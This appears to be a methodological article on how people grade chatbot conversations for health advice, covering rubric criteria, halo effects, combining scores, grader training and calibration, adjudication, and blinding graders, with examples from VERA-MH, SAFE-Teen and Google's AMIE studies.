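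The paper reports clinicians' agreement only for the 22 criteria together, but it reports chatbots' results for each criterion. For instance, chatbots failed to respond to indirect signs of suicide risk 52% of the time, even when a system prompt told them they were talking to a teenager. The reliability of that figure depends partly on how well clinicians agree on what an indirect sign is, which the pooled alpha doesn't show.

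A criterion should also apply when the chatbot fails to ask questions. If the double-dose criterion applied only once the man had mentioned the cold remedy, a chatbot that never asked might never be graded on it. To prevent this, Mock and colleagues had the simulated teenager bring up withheld information later if the chatbot didn't ask for it. The insurer's man does the same in his fifth message. Tying the criterion to the scenario would be safer still, because it would then apply to every conversation with him.

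Clinicians also found it hard to tell a partial failure from a complete one, and 14 of the 22 criteria allow a partial rating. The choice between the two affects the results. When Mock and colleagues added the prompt about the user's age, failures on the criterion about emotional dependence fell from 54% to 15%, but partial ratings grew from 42% to 67% and full passes rose only from about 4% to 18%. The improvement would therefore look much larger in a report that gave only the failure rate than in one that gave only the pass rate.

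### When one impression colours every score

A nurse's general impression of a conversation can influence her marks for accuracy, attention, safety and clarity, which psychologists call the halo effect. When this happens, the insurer has four marks that all reflect the same impression and should not treat them as four separate pieces of evidence.

In *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?* (Müller, Barroso Gstrein and colleagues, 2026), crowd workers read 200 conversations in which one person recommended films to another. About five workers scored each conversation from 1 to 5 on 18 criteria. Thirteen of the criteria formed three groups, and scores within each group were closely correlated. The correlation was strongest among satisfaction, trust, intention to use the service and intention to buy. Another group contained accuracy, usefulness, ease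 of use and three other criteria. The remaining five criteria, including humanness and rapport, were less closely correlated with the others, but the workers' scores were least reliable on humanness and rapport.

Müller and colleagues conclude that most of the scores reflected a single impression of quality. This is plausible for some criteria, such as whether the person would buy something. A stranger reading a transcript has little evidence about that and will probably judge by whether the conversation seemed good. But correlated scores don't prove a halo effect, because a recommender who understands a request well may really be more accurate, more useful and more trustworthy.

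The insurer could separate these explanations by comparing marks within and between nurses. Suppose Nora's marks for accuracy correlate strongly with her own marks for clarity, but only weakly with Petra's marks for clarity on the same conversations. Then Nora's general impression of each conversation is probably affecting both of her marks. If the two correlations are equally strong, accurate conversations may simply tend to be clear. The insurer could also include a few conversations that are very well written but medically wrong, and check whether their accuracy marks are as low as they should be.

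A response's style may affect the marks graders give its substance. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) raises the possibility that graders more readily believe a statement that sounds confident, and that complex language makes its writer seem knowledgeable. For example, a nurse in a hurry might check a dose recommendation only if it sounds hesitant.

Giving graders less to judge at once can help them agree. In the first trial of ABC-Eval, graders worked through three tasks with four to nine labels in each, and complained that they couldn't keep track of them all. Finch, Finch and Choi then split the work into tasks of one to four related labels, and alpha rose from 0.18 to 0.49. The second trial also used more experienced graders and different conversations. Among only the graders with graduate-level education, alpha rose less, from 0.39 to 0.50. The nurses could score safety on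 one reading and clarity on another, though reading everything twice would nearly double the cost.

Müller and colleagues recommend cutting the list down to a few stable criteria, such as satisfaction and usefulness. This loses little for film recommendations. The insurer should be more careful, because scores on two criteria can agree in 95 conversations out of 100 but differ in the five that matter. It needs a separate safety mark because a clear, friendly reply could still poison someone.

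### Turning several criteria into one score

Averaging seems like the neutral way to combine criteria, but it assumes that a strength in one makes up for a weakness in another. Suppose the nurses give two conversations these marks:

| | Accuracy | Attention | Safety | Clarity | Average | Average with safety counted three times | Lowest mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation 1 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 5 | 4.00 | 3.00 | 1 |
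| Conversation 2 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3.75 | 3.83 | 3 |

The plain average puts the dangerous conversation ahead. Counting safety three times reverses the order, as would any safety weight above one and a third. The insurer might reasonably pick a weight of one, two or five, so it has to choose before it knows which chatbot would score higher under each. HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical answers, also uses weighted points, and physicians write the criteria for each conversation. However, a weighted average still gives the dangerous conversation a decent score of 3.

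People don't seem to average separate qualities when they give an overall score. In *Deconstruct to Reconstruct a Configurable Evaluation Metric for Open-Domain Dialogue Systems* (Phy, Zhao and Aizawa, 2020), graders scored single replies on separate qualities and also overall. Being understandable did little for a reply's overall score unless the reply also made sense. Combining the separate scores in a hierarchy that reflected this matched the overall scores better than a plain average did. The insurer could similarly give credit for clarity only when the advice is accurate, since clear writing makes wrong advice easier to follow.

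A stricter rule is to judge a conversation by its worst fault. Mock and colleagues told their automated grader to give the worst rating whenever a criterion came up more than once in a conversation. This suits dangers that later good behaviour can't undo. But the result then depends on a single mark, so one misread message or one severe nurse can fail a conversation, whereas averaging would reduce the effect of the error.

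The rule also raises the failure rate as researchers run more tests. Mock and colleagues wrote roughly nine versions of each scenario, varying the teenager's behavior, and counted a chatbot as failing a criterion in a scenario if it failed in any version. A chatbot with an independent 5% chance of failing in each version would fail at least one of nine versions 37% of the time. The true effect in *SAFE-Teen* is probably smaller, because failures in similar versions tend to occur together and not every criterion applies in every version. But the study's overall failure rate of 43.3% without the prompt about age is not the share of conversations that went wrong, so comparing it with the rate from a study that ran each scenario once would be unfair.

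## Choosing, training and calibrating graders

Suppose chatbot A tells the man with flu that he would feel ill by now if he had taken too much paracetamol. One of the insurer's members might find that clear and reassuring. A nurse should know that paracetamol poisoning can cause few symptoms on the first day and would mark the reply as dangerous. Both could be following the same rubric, so the result depends on who the insurer hires and how it prepares them.

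### Four groups of graders on the same conversations

Finch, Finch and Choi (2024), in *Exploring the Impact of Human Evaluator Group on Chat-Oriented Dialogue Evaluation*, varied who graded the 400 ABC-Eval conversations. They already had scores from the 46 students who had talked to the chatbots and from 32 crowd workers with good records at Surge, an annotation company. They added eight students who only read the transcripts and three chatbot developers who had not worked on any of the four chatbots. Every group followed the same instructions for the 1 to 5 scores and the pairwise choices.

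The crowd workers and the students who had chatted rarely agreed about individual conversations. Alpha between the two groups' scores for overall quality was 0.23. Alpha between two crowd workers was not much higher, at 0.29, so most of the disagreement was between individuals rather than between groups.

Low agreement on single conversations need not change which chatbot wins. One group can also give every chatbot a point more than another group does and still find the same gaps between them. Finch and colleagues therefore measured how far apart each group placed each pair of chatbots, in standard deviations for the scores and on a similar scale for win rates. They then compared the groups:

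*difference between two groups = average, over the six pairs of chatbots, of |gap found by group 1 − gap found by group 2|*

This difference between groups rarely exceeded 0.2 for the 1 to 5 scores, unless one group was the developers, and it was generally larger for the pairwise choices. A grader who sees little difference between two conversations can give both a 4, but she must pick one in a pairwise choice, so small differences in taste between groups may decide many comparisons. The comparison between methods is approximate because their gaps are measured on different scales.

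The developers differed from other groups by more than 0.4 on many qualities, mainly because they saw bigger gaps between the chatbots. On grammar, their average gap was 1.10, against 0.43 to 0.58 for the other groups. Some of this is probably chance, because there were only three developers, they scored 177 of the 400 conversations, and noise inflates an average gap that ignores which chatbot was ahead. Finch and colleagues advise against using developers to find out what ordinary people would think of a chatbot. The developers' scores may still be right, since someone who builds chatbots may notice faults that a student misses.

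The crowd workers and the eight students who had also only read the transcripts agreed on whether a chatbot contradicted itself more closely than any other pair of groups. The researchers suggest that outsiders judge such things more evenly because they have no emotional reaction to the conversation. However, outsiders can be hard to recruit. Students were keen to chat with the chatbots, but few wanted to grade other people's conversations, and several months of recruiting produced only these eight.

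For the insurer, the choice of grader depends on the criterion. Nurses should judge accuracy and safety. Members could judge clarity, because a nurse may understand an explanation that would confuse a member.

### What outsiders can judge from a transcript

Members who read transcripts would stand in for the people who had the conversations. Müller and colleagues asked their crowd workers to do this by scoring each film recommendation from the viewpoint of the person looking for a film. They put a nonsensical conversation in every batch of ten and removed workers who failed to spot it.

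To estimate reliability, they split the variation in scores into differences between conversations, differences in graders' severity and whatever was left over:

*reliability of one grader = variation between conversations ÷ (variation between conversations + variation in severity + leftover variation)*

Averaging the scores of several graders divides the last two terms by the number of graders. The table gives the results for some of the 18 criteria. The last column shows how many graders would have to score each conversation for reliability to reach 0.75, estimated with the same formula. Müller and colleagues call reliability above 0.75 good.

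| Criterion | One grader | Average of about five | Graders needed for 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.30 | 0.69 | 7 |
| Satisfaction | 0.30 | 0.69 | 7 |
| Trust | 0.26 | 0.64 | 9 |
| Intention to buy | 0.22 | 0.60 | 11 |
| Rapport | 0.15 | 0.47 | 17 |
| Humanness | 0.12 | 0.41 | 22 |

A simpler model with no separate term for severity gave a reliability of zero for 17 of the 18 criteria. Müller and colleagues conclude that differences in severity had hidden the differences between conversations. Their explanation is hard to reconcile with the table, because severity also lowers reliability in the formula above. A problem in fitting the simpler model seems more likely.

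These figures measure agreement among outsiders, and the study has no scores from the participants. But low reliability limits how well outsiders could match them, because the correlation between a set of scores and anything else cannot, on average, exceed the square root of the scores' reliability. One outsider's score for humanness could therefore correlate at most 0.35 with what the participants felt, and the average of five outsiders' scores at most 0.64. For accuracy, the limits are 0.55 and 0.83. Several outsiders might stand in for users in judging whether a recommendation was accurate, but one outsider is a poor guide to rapport. The real match may be well below these limits, as it was when coaching experts tried to judge whether a chatbot had motivated its users.

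### Training, step by step

Training starts with a written guideline, which contains the rubric, worked examples and rulings on borderline cases. The guideline for *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026), a study of chatbot advice, also requires graders to explain every lowest or highest score. If a grader gives a conversation a 1 for safety, the trainer can learn from the explanation whether the grader misunderstood the criterion or saw a danger that the others missed.

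Next, all the graders score the same practice conversations without seeing one another's scores. The practice set should include borderline cases and examples of each chatbot's style. It should stay out of the final results, because graders who have discussed a conversation can no longer judge it independently. *EvoCowork* (2026), which tests AI systems on office tasks, had its graders practise on eight outputs and then discarded the scores.

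The graders then meet to discuss where they differed. In *When Empathy Misses the Goal*, two graders score ten responses from 0 to 3 and discuss every gap of two points or more. One-point gaps fall below that threshold even when the same grader is always lower, so the guideline also requires them to look for consistent differences.

After the meeting, the researchers should revise the guideline. In *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents* (2026), three graders scored five practice sessions with voice chatbots and met a moderator to settle their disagreements. They agreed on how to read the ambiguous parts of the rubric but left its wording unchanged and recorded their interpretations only informally. This may be enough when the same three people go on to grade everything. In the insurer's study, Petra and Sam join later. If Nora and Omar have agreed that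 "see your doctor" is no use at two in the morning but nobody has written this down, Petra and Sam may score that advice differently. Because they read mostly chatbot B's conversations, the difference would affect the comparison.

The revised guideline needs a test on new conversations, because graders may remember the answers to the old ones. Researchers who grade recorded therapy sessions often set a threshold that graders must reach to qualify. In *Using a Single Measure To Assess Adherence and Differentiation in Family Therapy*, two doctoral students read the manual, scored five sessions together, scored ten separately and discussed them, and then scored another 30 separately. On each item, the intraclass correlation for the average of their two scores had to reach about 0.6. That corresponds to about 0.43 for one grader, so the threshold was reasonable only because both students went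 on to score every session.

*Development and Evaluation of a Component Level Implementation Fidelity Rating System* used a stricter threshold. Trainees had to score at least six sessions and reach an average single-grader reliability above 0.70 with a lead grader. One trainee never reached it and contributed no scores. The insurer should set a threshold for each criterion, since an average across all four could let through a nurse who judges clarity well and safety badly.

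The threshold should apply to scores graders give before any discussion, as it does in the plan for *Assessing fidelity of cognitive behavioral therapy in rural VA clinics*. Two graders practise on at least five sessions and stop once they have agreed on 80% of items in two sessions in a row. However, a pair that reaches 80% in only half its sessions will eventually do so twice in a row. A fixed set of test conversations would be harder to pass by luck.

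Once live grading starts, the nurses should stop discussing conversations with one another. If Nora asks Omar what he thinks of a reply, their scores are no longer independent. She can ask the trainer instead, who can send the same written ruling to everyone and note which earlier scores it affects. The researchers should also keep measuring agreement, because graders' standards can drift. In the family therapy study, the graders received more training when agreement on an item fell below the threshold. But they also met regularly to discuss questions, which may have helped keep their agreement high.

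Even thorough preparation may not produce close agreement. In *Towards Scalable Measurement of Durable Skills* (2026), experts scored conversations for skill in resolving conflicts and managing projects. After several rounds of calibration, their agreement was only 0.45 to 0.64 on Cohen's kappa, another coefficient that corrects for chance agreement.

### VERA-MH before and after calibration

The developers of VERA-MH, a test of how safely chatbots respond to suicide risk, published results from before and after they overhauled their grading. The *VERA-MH Concept Paper* describes the October 2025 pilot, in which 15 clinicians rated simulated conversations on five dimensions, with at least three clinicians rating each conversation. Two clinicians who rated the same conversation gave matching answers 43% of the time. Agreement ranged from 36% on whether the chatbot took appropriate action to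 48% on whether it detected the risk. The researchers blamed limited training and unclear differences between the response options. They had already counted "neutral" and "missed opportunity" as the same answer, so confusion between those two does not explain the low agreement.

They then revised the rubric using public comments and gave clinicians a form with 30 items, most of them yes-or-no questions. For each dimension, the form begins with questions about the most harmful faults, such as failing to give a specific crisis line that is open at all hours. If the clinician answers yes to any of these, the software records "high potential for harm" and moves to the next dimension. If she answers no to all of them, she sees questions about lesser faults. If she finds none of those, the software records "best practice". The clinician therefore only has to decide whether a fault occurred, not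 how bad it is.

*VERA-MH* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026), an earlier version of their validation paper, describes how six counsellors and therapists trained to grade conversations. They attended teaching sessions and scored 40 practice conversations over three rounds. A psychologist's scores for the same conversations served as the reference standard, and an expert gave the trainees feedback in small groups and individually. The four trainees whose scores were closest to the reference joined two psychologists as the study's graders. All six graders worked for Spring Health, the company that developed VERA-MH.

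One psychologist and two of the others then independently scored each of the 90 conversations. Alpha was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.71 to 0.82). All three clinicians gave the same rating on 336 of the 450 judgements (74.7%). Pairs of clinicians agreed 83% of the time, compared with 43% in the pilot.

This is a large improvement, but we can't tell how much of it came from training, because the rubric, the form, the conversations and most or all of the graders changed at the same time. The researchers had also dropped the two trainees who differed most from the reference, which would raise agreement even if nobody had learned anything from the training. If the insurer copied only the practice sessions, it might see much less improvement.

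Bentley and colleagues' pooled alpha of 0.77 is higher than the alpha for any of the five dimensions, which ranged from 0.45 for supportive conversation to 0.74 for keeping to the limits of AI. Pooling can produce this result when typical ratings differ between dimensions, because the pooled alpha also reflects clinicians' agreement that chatbots generally do badly on one dimension and well on another. For ratings of whether a chatbot was supportive, the relevant figure is 0.45.

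When two clinicians disagreed, the most common combination was "best practice" from one and "high potential for harm" from the other (63 of the 229 mismatches). The form probably contributes to this because one serious fault determines the rating for a dimension. If one clinician notices that a crisis line is missing and the other overlooks it, their ratings can end up at opposite extremes.

Bentley and colleagues checked for drift after every 30 conversations and gave the clinicians general feedback. Alpha was 0.81 for the first 30 conversations, 0.78 for the first 60 and 0.77 for all 90. Because each figure includes the earlier conversations, they would partly hide a fall in agreement on the later ones. Each set of 30 came from a different chatbot. In practice sessions, clinicians had agreed less about chatbots with long replies covering many points, so the decline could come from the chatbots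 or the clinicians. Mixing the three chatbots in every set would have separated these explanations.

### What controlled studies of training show

Training showed its clearest benefit in a randomised trial with reviewers of research grants. Sattler, McKnight and colleagues (2015), in *Grant Peer Review*, recruited 75 professors of public health and showed some of them an 11-minute video about the nine-point scale used by the US National Institutes of Health. All the professors then tried to match four descriptions of a proposal to the right scores. Those who had seen the video got 74% right and had a reliability of 0.89, compared with 35% and 0.61 for the rest.

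The descriptions came word for word from the scale's definitions, which the video had just explained. The trial therefore tested whether professors knew that a strong proposal with one moderate weakness should get a 5, not whether they could recognise such a proposal. Sattler and colleagues call their results a probable best case. Still, experienced reviewers gained about as much as new ones, even though they had served on 19 panels on average and said they knew the scale well. The insurer should not assume that Nora knows what a 3 means on its rubric because she has been a nurse for 20 years.

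Training has weaker results when graders judge a real performance. *Examiner training and calibration for simulated clinical examinations* (Thampy, Callanan and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 20 studies of people who examine trainee health professionals. Some found modest improvements in reliability or accuracy, and others found little change or stricter marking. In a 1980 experiment, 18 examiners scored videos of neurological examinations and then had either no training, a 30-minute session, or the same session plus two hours of group discussion. When they scored the same videos again two months later, training had not significantly improved their agreement.

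*Rater Training in Medical Education* describes two small studies of surgeons that were also inconclusive. In one, eight surgeons scored a video of someone tying a knot, and the reliability coefficient was 0.71 for those who had watched a video about common grading errors and 0.80 for those who had not. In the other, 44 surgeons had short or intensive training in applying a common standard. Accuracy was 80% after the short training and 88% after the intensive training, a difference that could be due to chance.

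Training can look much more effective in studies without a comparison group. In *Development and validity evidence for the resident-led large group teaching assessment instrument*, reliability rose from 0.04 to 0.64 after graders were trained. Some of that gain could have come from practice with the form, which untrained graders would also have had. Psychotherapy researchers train their graders at length, but they tend to report only how well the trained graders agree. In *Assessing mentalization in practice*, for example, reliability for one trained grader ranged from 0.64 to 0.95 across parts of the scale. Without untrained graders for comparison, nobody can tell how much of that reliability came from training.

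Training can also make graders stricter. In one study that Thampy and colleagues reviewed, untrained examiners gave higher marks than trained ones. Sattler and colleagues found that untrained professors were too generous to weaker proposals. If Nora and Omar graded most of chatbot A's conversations before their training, and Petra and Sam graded most of chatbot B's after theirs, A would gain an unfair advantage.

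On this evidence, the insurer should teach the nurses what each score means, which is quick and seems to work. There is weaker evidence that long discussions would make them better judges. Thampy and colleagues found the clearest benefits for borderline performances, so the practice set should include many conversations that only just pass or fail.

### Agreement on the wrong answer

Suppose chatbot A replies to 40 dangerous late-night messages with only "see your doctor". Before training, Nora and Omar pass these replies on safety because they refer the user to a professional. Petra and Sam fail them because the surgery is closed and the user needs help now. The trainer, who is used to daytime clinics, rules that any referral counts. All four nurses follow the ruling, so they now agree on every reply. The average pass rate rises from 50% to 100%, although all 40 replies should fail.

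Before calibration, the insurer could have noticed a problem from the split between the nurses, but afterwards nothing in the scores reveals one. The pairs of researchers in *Common Law Annotations* had the same difficulty when each pair's discussions led it to a different meaning of "information content". Thampy and colleagues describe an unresolved tension over whether calibration should make examiners' scores converge or help examiners share the reasoning behind their scores. The nurses' scores could converge because the nurses understand the danger better or because they have learned what the trainer wants.

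In the 113 cases where VERA-MH's three clinicians split two to one, the psychologist was in the minority only 7 times, whereas chance alone would give about 38. The study had trained the therapists against a psychologist's scores and kept those who matched best, so they may have agreed with the psychologist because they shared sound clinical judgement or because they had learned that psychologist's mistakes.

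To check for this, the insurer needs evidence that doesn't come from the trainer. It could ask a poisons specialist to decide the correct answers for some test conversations. It could also have a second trainer train two more nurses on the same guideline. If the new pair agree with each other but not with the first four, the trainers have probably taught different standards.

### Settling disagreements after scoring

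Researchers often need a single final answer for each conversation even when graders disagree. Reaching one is called adjudication, and it should begin only after all graders have submitted their scores. In *EvoCowork*, two graders independently mark each requirement as satisfied, partially satisfied or not satisfied, and a third decides any they disagree on. The pairs rotate within each panel of three, so every grader takes a turn as adjudicator.

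Bentley and colleagues settled differences among three clinicians by taking the majority rating, and used the psychologist's rating in the one case where all three differed. Li and Shen (2026), in *Decision Sufficiency of Learned Representation Interfaces for Safe Generative Control*, had two graders score 528 chatbot responses. Under rules set in advance, 100 of these went to joint adjudication, and the researchers averaged the two scores for the rest. Setting the rules beforehand prevents researchers from reopening only the scores they dislike.

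Adjudication can correct many individual mistakes. If each nurse misses 20% of dangerous replies, and their mistakes are independent, two nurses would both miss 4% of the dangerous replies and disagree about 32%. A third nurse with the same miss rate, deciding those disagreements, would miss another 6.4% of all dangerous replies. The final answers would therefore miss 10.4%, about half as many as one nurse alone.

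The 4% that both nurses missed would never reach the adjudicator. If the nurses all overlooked the same dangers, perhaps because their trainer had taught them to, they would not disagree about them, and the full 20% would still be missed after adjudication. The insurer should therefore also send the adjudicator a random sample of the conversations on which the nurses agreed.

Researchers must keep the graders' original scores and calculate reliability from them, because the final answers show no disagreement once an adjudicator has settled every difference. If a report gives only the final answers, a panel that disagreed on a third of the dangerous replies can appear unanimous.

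## Hiding from graders which chatbot they are reading

Suppose the insurer's director has told everyone that she hopes chatbot A wins, because it is cheaper. If each transcript carries the chatbot's name, Nora may forgive A for a vaguely worded dose and mark B down for the same wording. Blinding prevents this by withholding information that could affect a grader's judgement. Other details need hiding too, though the name is the most obvious.

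| What to hide | From whom | What can happen otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot's name and maker | Graders, and users if they are real people | Reputation affects borderline scores |
| Whether a person or a machine wrote the replies | The same people | Graders score the same words differently |
| What the researchers hope to find | Graders, and anyone who edits the transcripts | Graders look harder for one side's faults |
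| Other graders' scores | Each grader, until she has submitted her own | Graders copy one another, so agreement looks too high |
| An automated grader's verdict | Graders whose scores will be used to check it | Graders drift towards the verdict they are meant to test |

Grading software can hide scores and verdicts by not displaying them. The source of a conversation is much harder to hide because the replies contain clues. A study that compares a chatbot with doctors needs to hide which replies a machine wrote. The insurer's graders can know that a machine wrote all of the replies, since A and B are both chatbots.

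### How labels change scores

The best evidence comes from experiments that change only the label on a text. Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024), in *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, showed people identical advice labelled as coming from a physician, an AI, or a physician using AI. Participants who thought an AI was involved, even alongside a physician, rated the advice as less reliable and less empathetic and were less willing to follow it.

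*AI can help people feel heard, but an AI label diminishes this impact* (Yin, Jia and Wakslak, 2024) separated the effect of who wrote a reply from the effect of who people believed wrote it. Replies written by an AI made people feel more heard than replies written by humans, but people felt less heard when they believed a reply came from an AI. In a study without blinding, these two effects could cancel out, and the chatbot would seem no better than a human even if it wrote better replies.

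*Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin et al., 2025) found a similar preference for the human label across nine studies. Participants also gave lower ratings to replies labelled as human when they suspected, without prompting, that an AI had helped write them. Removing the label may therefore achieve little if graders can guess the source.

Users' beliefs about whom they are talking to can also change the conversation. *Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations* (Nagda, Lee et al., 2026) cites research in which patients described their symptoms less well when they believed they were talking to a chatbot rather than a physician. Poorer descriptions may lead the chatbot to give poorer advice, and blinding the graders afterwards can't correct for that.

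These experiments compared the labels "human" and "AI", and the participants were mostly members of the public. Medical specialists may react differently to the same labels. The insurer also can't use these experiments to estimate how much a nurse's scores would change if she knew which of two companies had made a chatbot.

### Blinding in Google's AMIE studies

AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) is a Google chatbot that interviews patients and suggests diagnoses. Google's researchers have compared it with primary care physicians in several studies, and blinding became harder as the studies moved closer to ordinary medical practice.

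The first, *Towards Conversational Diagnostic AI* (Tu, Palepu and colleagues, 2024), used 149 scenarios, in each of which an actor playing the patient had two text conversations, one with AMIE and one with a physician, in random order. The researchers didn't tell the actors which was which, and they instructed both AMIE and the physicians never to reveal whether they were human. A specialist then graded both conversations, also in random order and without being told the source. AMIE scored significantly better on 28 of the specialists' 32 criteria and 24 of the actors' 26.

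A single specialist graded both conversations in each pair, so her harshness or leniency applied to both, though her personal preferences could still favour one. The published version, *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence* (Tu, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2025), used 159 scenarios and had three specialists grade both conversations for each one. The researchers took the median of the three ratings, or the majority vote on whether a diagnosis was correct. In the updated results, which replace the earlier ones, AMIE was significantly better on 30 of the 32 criteria graded by specialists and 25 of the 26 graded by actors.

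Taking the median of three specialists' ratings protects the result from one specialist with strong feelings about AI, but it gives less protection if two of them recognise AMIE and share an attitude towards it. *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence* acknowledges in its supplement that AMIE's style differed notably from the physicians', which limited how far the study was blind in practice.

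Graders' beliefs about the source matter more for some criteria than for others. The specialists had each scenario's correct diagnosis, so these beliefs were unlikely to affect their judgment of whether a list contained it. The researchers also had AMIE make diagnoses from the physicians' conversations. According to an automated grader, these were about as accurate as AMIE's diagnoses from its own conversations, and more accurate than the physicians'. AMIE's lead on diagnosis is therefore unlikely to come from its conversational style. Its lead on empathy is less certain because there is no correct answer to check empathy ratings against.

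If the specialists shared the public's bias against AI, recognising AMIE would have lowered its scores, and its true lead would be larger than the reported one. If they were impressed by AI, its true lead would be smaller. Readers cannot tell the direction of the error from the grades alone, because it depends on the specialists' attitudes to AI.

Saab, Freyberg and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Conversational Diagnostic AI with Multimodal Reasoning*, kept the same design but let the actors send skin photographs, heart tracings and medical documents. Three specialists graded each of the 210 conversations (from 105 scenarios) without being told its source. AMIE did better on 29 of 32 general criteria and on 7 of 9 criteria about handling images. The images came from the scenarios, so they did not reveal the source. But AMIE's software took every conversation through the same stages, from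 history to a ranked list of five to ten possible conditions, then a plan and follow-up questions, so a specialist who had read several could learn to recognise the pattern.

In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), 100 real patients at a Boston clinic talked to AMIE before seeing a physician or nurse practitioner. The patients had consented to talk to an AI, so they could not be blinded when they rated the conversation. Graders could blindly compare AMIE's diagnoses and treatment plans with the clinicians', but not its conversations, because only AMIE held a text conversation with each patient.

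Three internists graded the diagnoses and plans for each patient, again without being told the source, and the researchers took the median grade. The AI and the clinicians did not differ significantly in the quality of their diagnoses or in the safety or appropriateness of their plans, but the clinicians' plans were more practical and cost-effective.

The eight internists who shared the grading were also authors of the paper, so they knew what the study was about. Some had supervised live conversations with AMIE, but none graded a case they had watched. The clinicians received AMIE's conversation and its list of possible diagnoses before the appointment. In 44 of the 60 surveys they returned, they reported having had a chance to read them. If they adopted some of AMIE's suggestions, their diagnoses would be closer to AMIE's than if they had worked independently.

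Nagda and colleagues again used actors in their video study, which had 100 scenarios. AMIE had no face on screen, so they asked the physicians to turn their cameras off. Everyone used the same video-call interface, and graders saw the consultations in random order. But AMIE's synthetic voice sounded different from a physician's, and the researchers say complete blinding remained difficult. They also tested a text version of AMIE, which was always distinguishable from a video call.

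| Study | Was the source hidden from patients or actors? | Was it hidden from graders? | Main remaining clue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text, 2024 and 2025 | Yes, but not its style | Yes, but not its style | Long, structured replies |
| Text and images, 2025 | Yes, but not its style | Yes, but not its style | A regular order of stages |
| Clinic, 2026 | No | Only for diagnoses and plans | The content of the plans |
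| Video, 2026 | Not fully | Not fully | Synthetic voice |

In the video study, the actors' empathy ratings for AMIE and the physicians did not differ significantly. In the published text study, actors had rated AMIE higher on every criterion except acknowledging mistakes. The actors in the video study may have recognized from the voice that they were talking to a machine and scored it lower. The physicians may also have done better on video because physicians are more used to talking than typing. The graders, who had recordings of the same calls, still rated AMIE higher on empathy, by 82% to 71%, so a simple bias against AI can't explain all the results.

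### What gives a chatbot away

The supplement to the published text study includes the physician's and AMIE's conversations for one scenario, about a 45-year-old woman with chest pain. The physician asks short questions, misspells "high", and ends by telling her to go to an emergency room if the pain returns. AMIE writes whole paragraphs, puts words such as "ARE" and "ALL" in capitals, explains two possible causes, and urges her to be seen in person immediately. A specialist who has read a few such pairs could probably tell which conversation is AMIE's without a label.

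In this pair, the clues are hard to separate from the quality of the advice. The same long reply recommends immediate assessment, a medical decision that deserves credit or blame, and uses capital letters, which are mostly a habit. Tu and colleagues suggest that AMIE's longer, more structured replies may have made it seem to have spent more time on the patient, which could partly explain its empathy scores.

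The length of the diagnosis lists could also reveal who wrote them. The physicians could name between three and ten conditions and averaged 5.36, while AMIE always named ten. A specialist who saw fewer than ten conditions could therefore be sure that a physician had written the list.

A physician may need a minute to type a paragraph that a chatbot produces in seconds. An actor waiting for the reply will notice the difference, but someone grading the transcript later won't, unless it shows the time of each message. Timing gives similar clues in speech. In the video study, AMIE sometimes went silent while processing, which confused some of the actors.

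The most direct clue is a chatbot's description of itself, such as saying that, as an AI, it can't examine the user. Before the first study of AMIE, Google used an automated critic during training to check that AMIE's replies did not reveal that it was a chatbot. Google repeated this rule in AMIE's instructions for the study.

When two chatbots compete, graders can also recognise a style without knowing whose it is. After ten conversations, a grader may notice that one chatbot always uses bullets and the other always begins with sympathy. If she first catches a dangerous error in the one that uses bullets, she may read its later replies more suspiciously. Replacing the names with codes wouldn't stop this, and keeping the same code for a chatbot in every conversation would make it worse, so each conversation should have its own code.

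### What it costs to remove the clues

The insurer can easily remove some clues by deleting logos and message times and showing every transcript in the same font. Other changes may remove part of what the graders are supposed to judge.

The clinic study did the most to hide from graders whether they were reading AMIE's work or the clinician's. For each patient, Brodeur and colleagues cut both lists of diagnoses to the same length. They then had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, rewrite both treatment plans under three headings: diagnostic steps, treatment and follow-up. Members of the team checked 270 outputs to make sure that the meaning had not changed.

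Shortening a list of diagnoses can remove the correct one. AMIE's full lists contained the patient's final diagnosis in 88 of 98 cases, but its first three suggestions contained it in only 73, so cutting the lists to three would have hidden the right diagnosis from graders in 15 cases. That may be fair, because a longer list has more chances to be right and gives a clinician more possibilities to rule out. But the researchers should decide beforehand whether a correct diagnosis in sixth place deserves credit.

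Rewriting works for a treatment plan because graders are judging the recommendations. It would not work for empathy or clarity, which depend on the wording. If a model rewrote both chatbots' replies to the man with flu, the nurses would largely be grading that model's wording. Rewriting could also favour one side. AMIE itself ran on Gemini 2.5 models in the clinic study, so the rewriting may have changed the clinicians' notes more than AMIE's plans.

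Adding a delay before each reply would hide a chatbot's speed from live users, but the study could no longer show whether people value quick answers. Turning off the physicians' cameras removed facial expressions and eye contact, which Nagda and colleagues acknowledge help build trust. This made their comparison fairer to the chatbot but less like an ordinary video appointment.

Hiding what a chatbot says about itself can also remove text that may be relevant to its safety score. For example, if chatbot A reminds the man with flu that it isn't a nurse, he may be more willing to ring a poisons helpline. Blinded grades can show whether the advice is good, but the insurer's members will know they are talking to a chatbot, as the clinic's patients did. The insurer therefore needs a separate study, with users who also know this, to find out whether members will trust and follow the advice.

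One solution is to prepare two versions of each conversation. Nora and Omar could grade accuracy and safety from plain text without bullets or headings, while Petra and Sam grade clarity from the original. No nurse would see both versions, and each pair would grade both chatbots. The plain text can leave out more clues to which chatbot wrote it, because formatting matters less to whether a dose is correct than to whether an answer is clear.

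### Testing whether blinding worked

Researchers can test blinding by asking graders to guess. After a nurse has submitted her scores for a conversation, the software asks whether it came from A, B or "don't know". The researchers then calculate a blinding index, a measure that statisticians developed for drug trials:

*blinding index = (correct guesses − incorrect guesses) ÷ all answers, including "don't know"*

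An index of 1 means that every answer was a correct guess. Zero means that right and wrong guesses were equally common, as they would be if graders tossed a coin or always answered "don't know". A negative index means that most guesses were wrong. Suppose the four nurses give these answers:

| Conversations | Guessed A | Guessed B | Don't know | Blinding index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 with chatbot A | 62 | 18 | 20 | (62 − 18) ÷ 100 = 0.44 |
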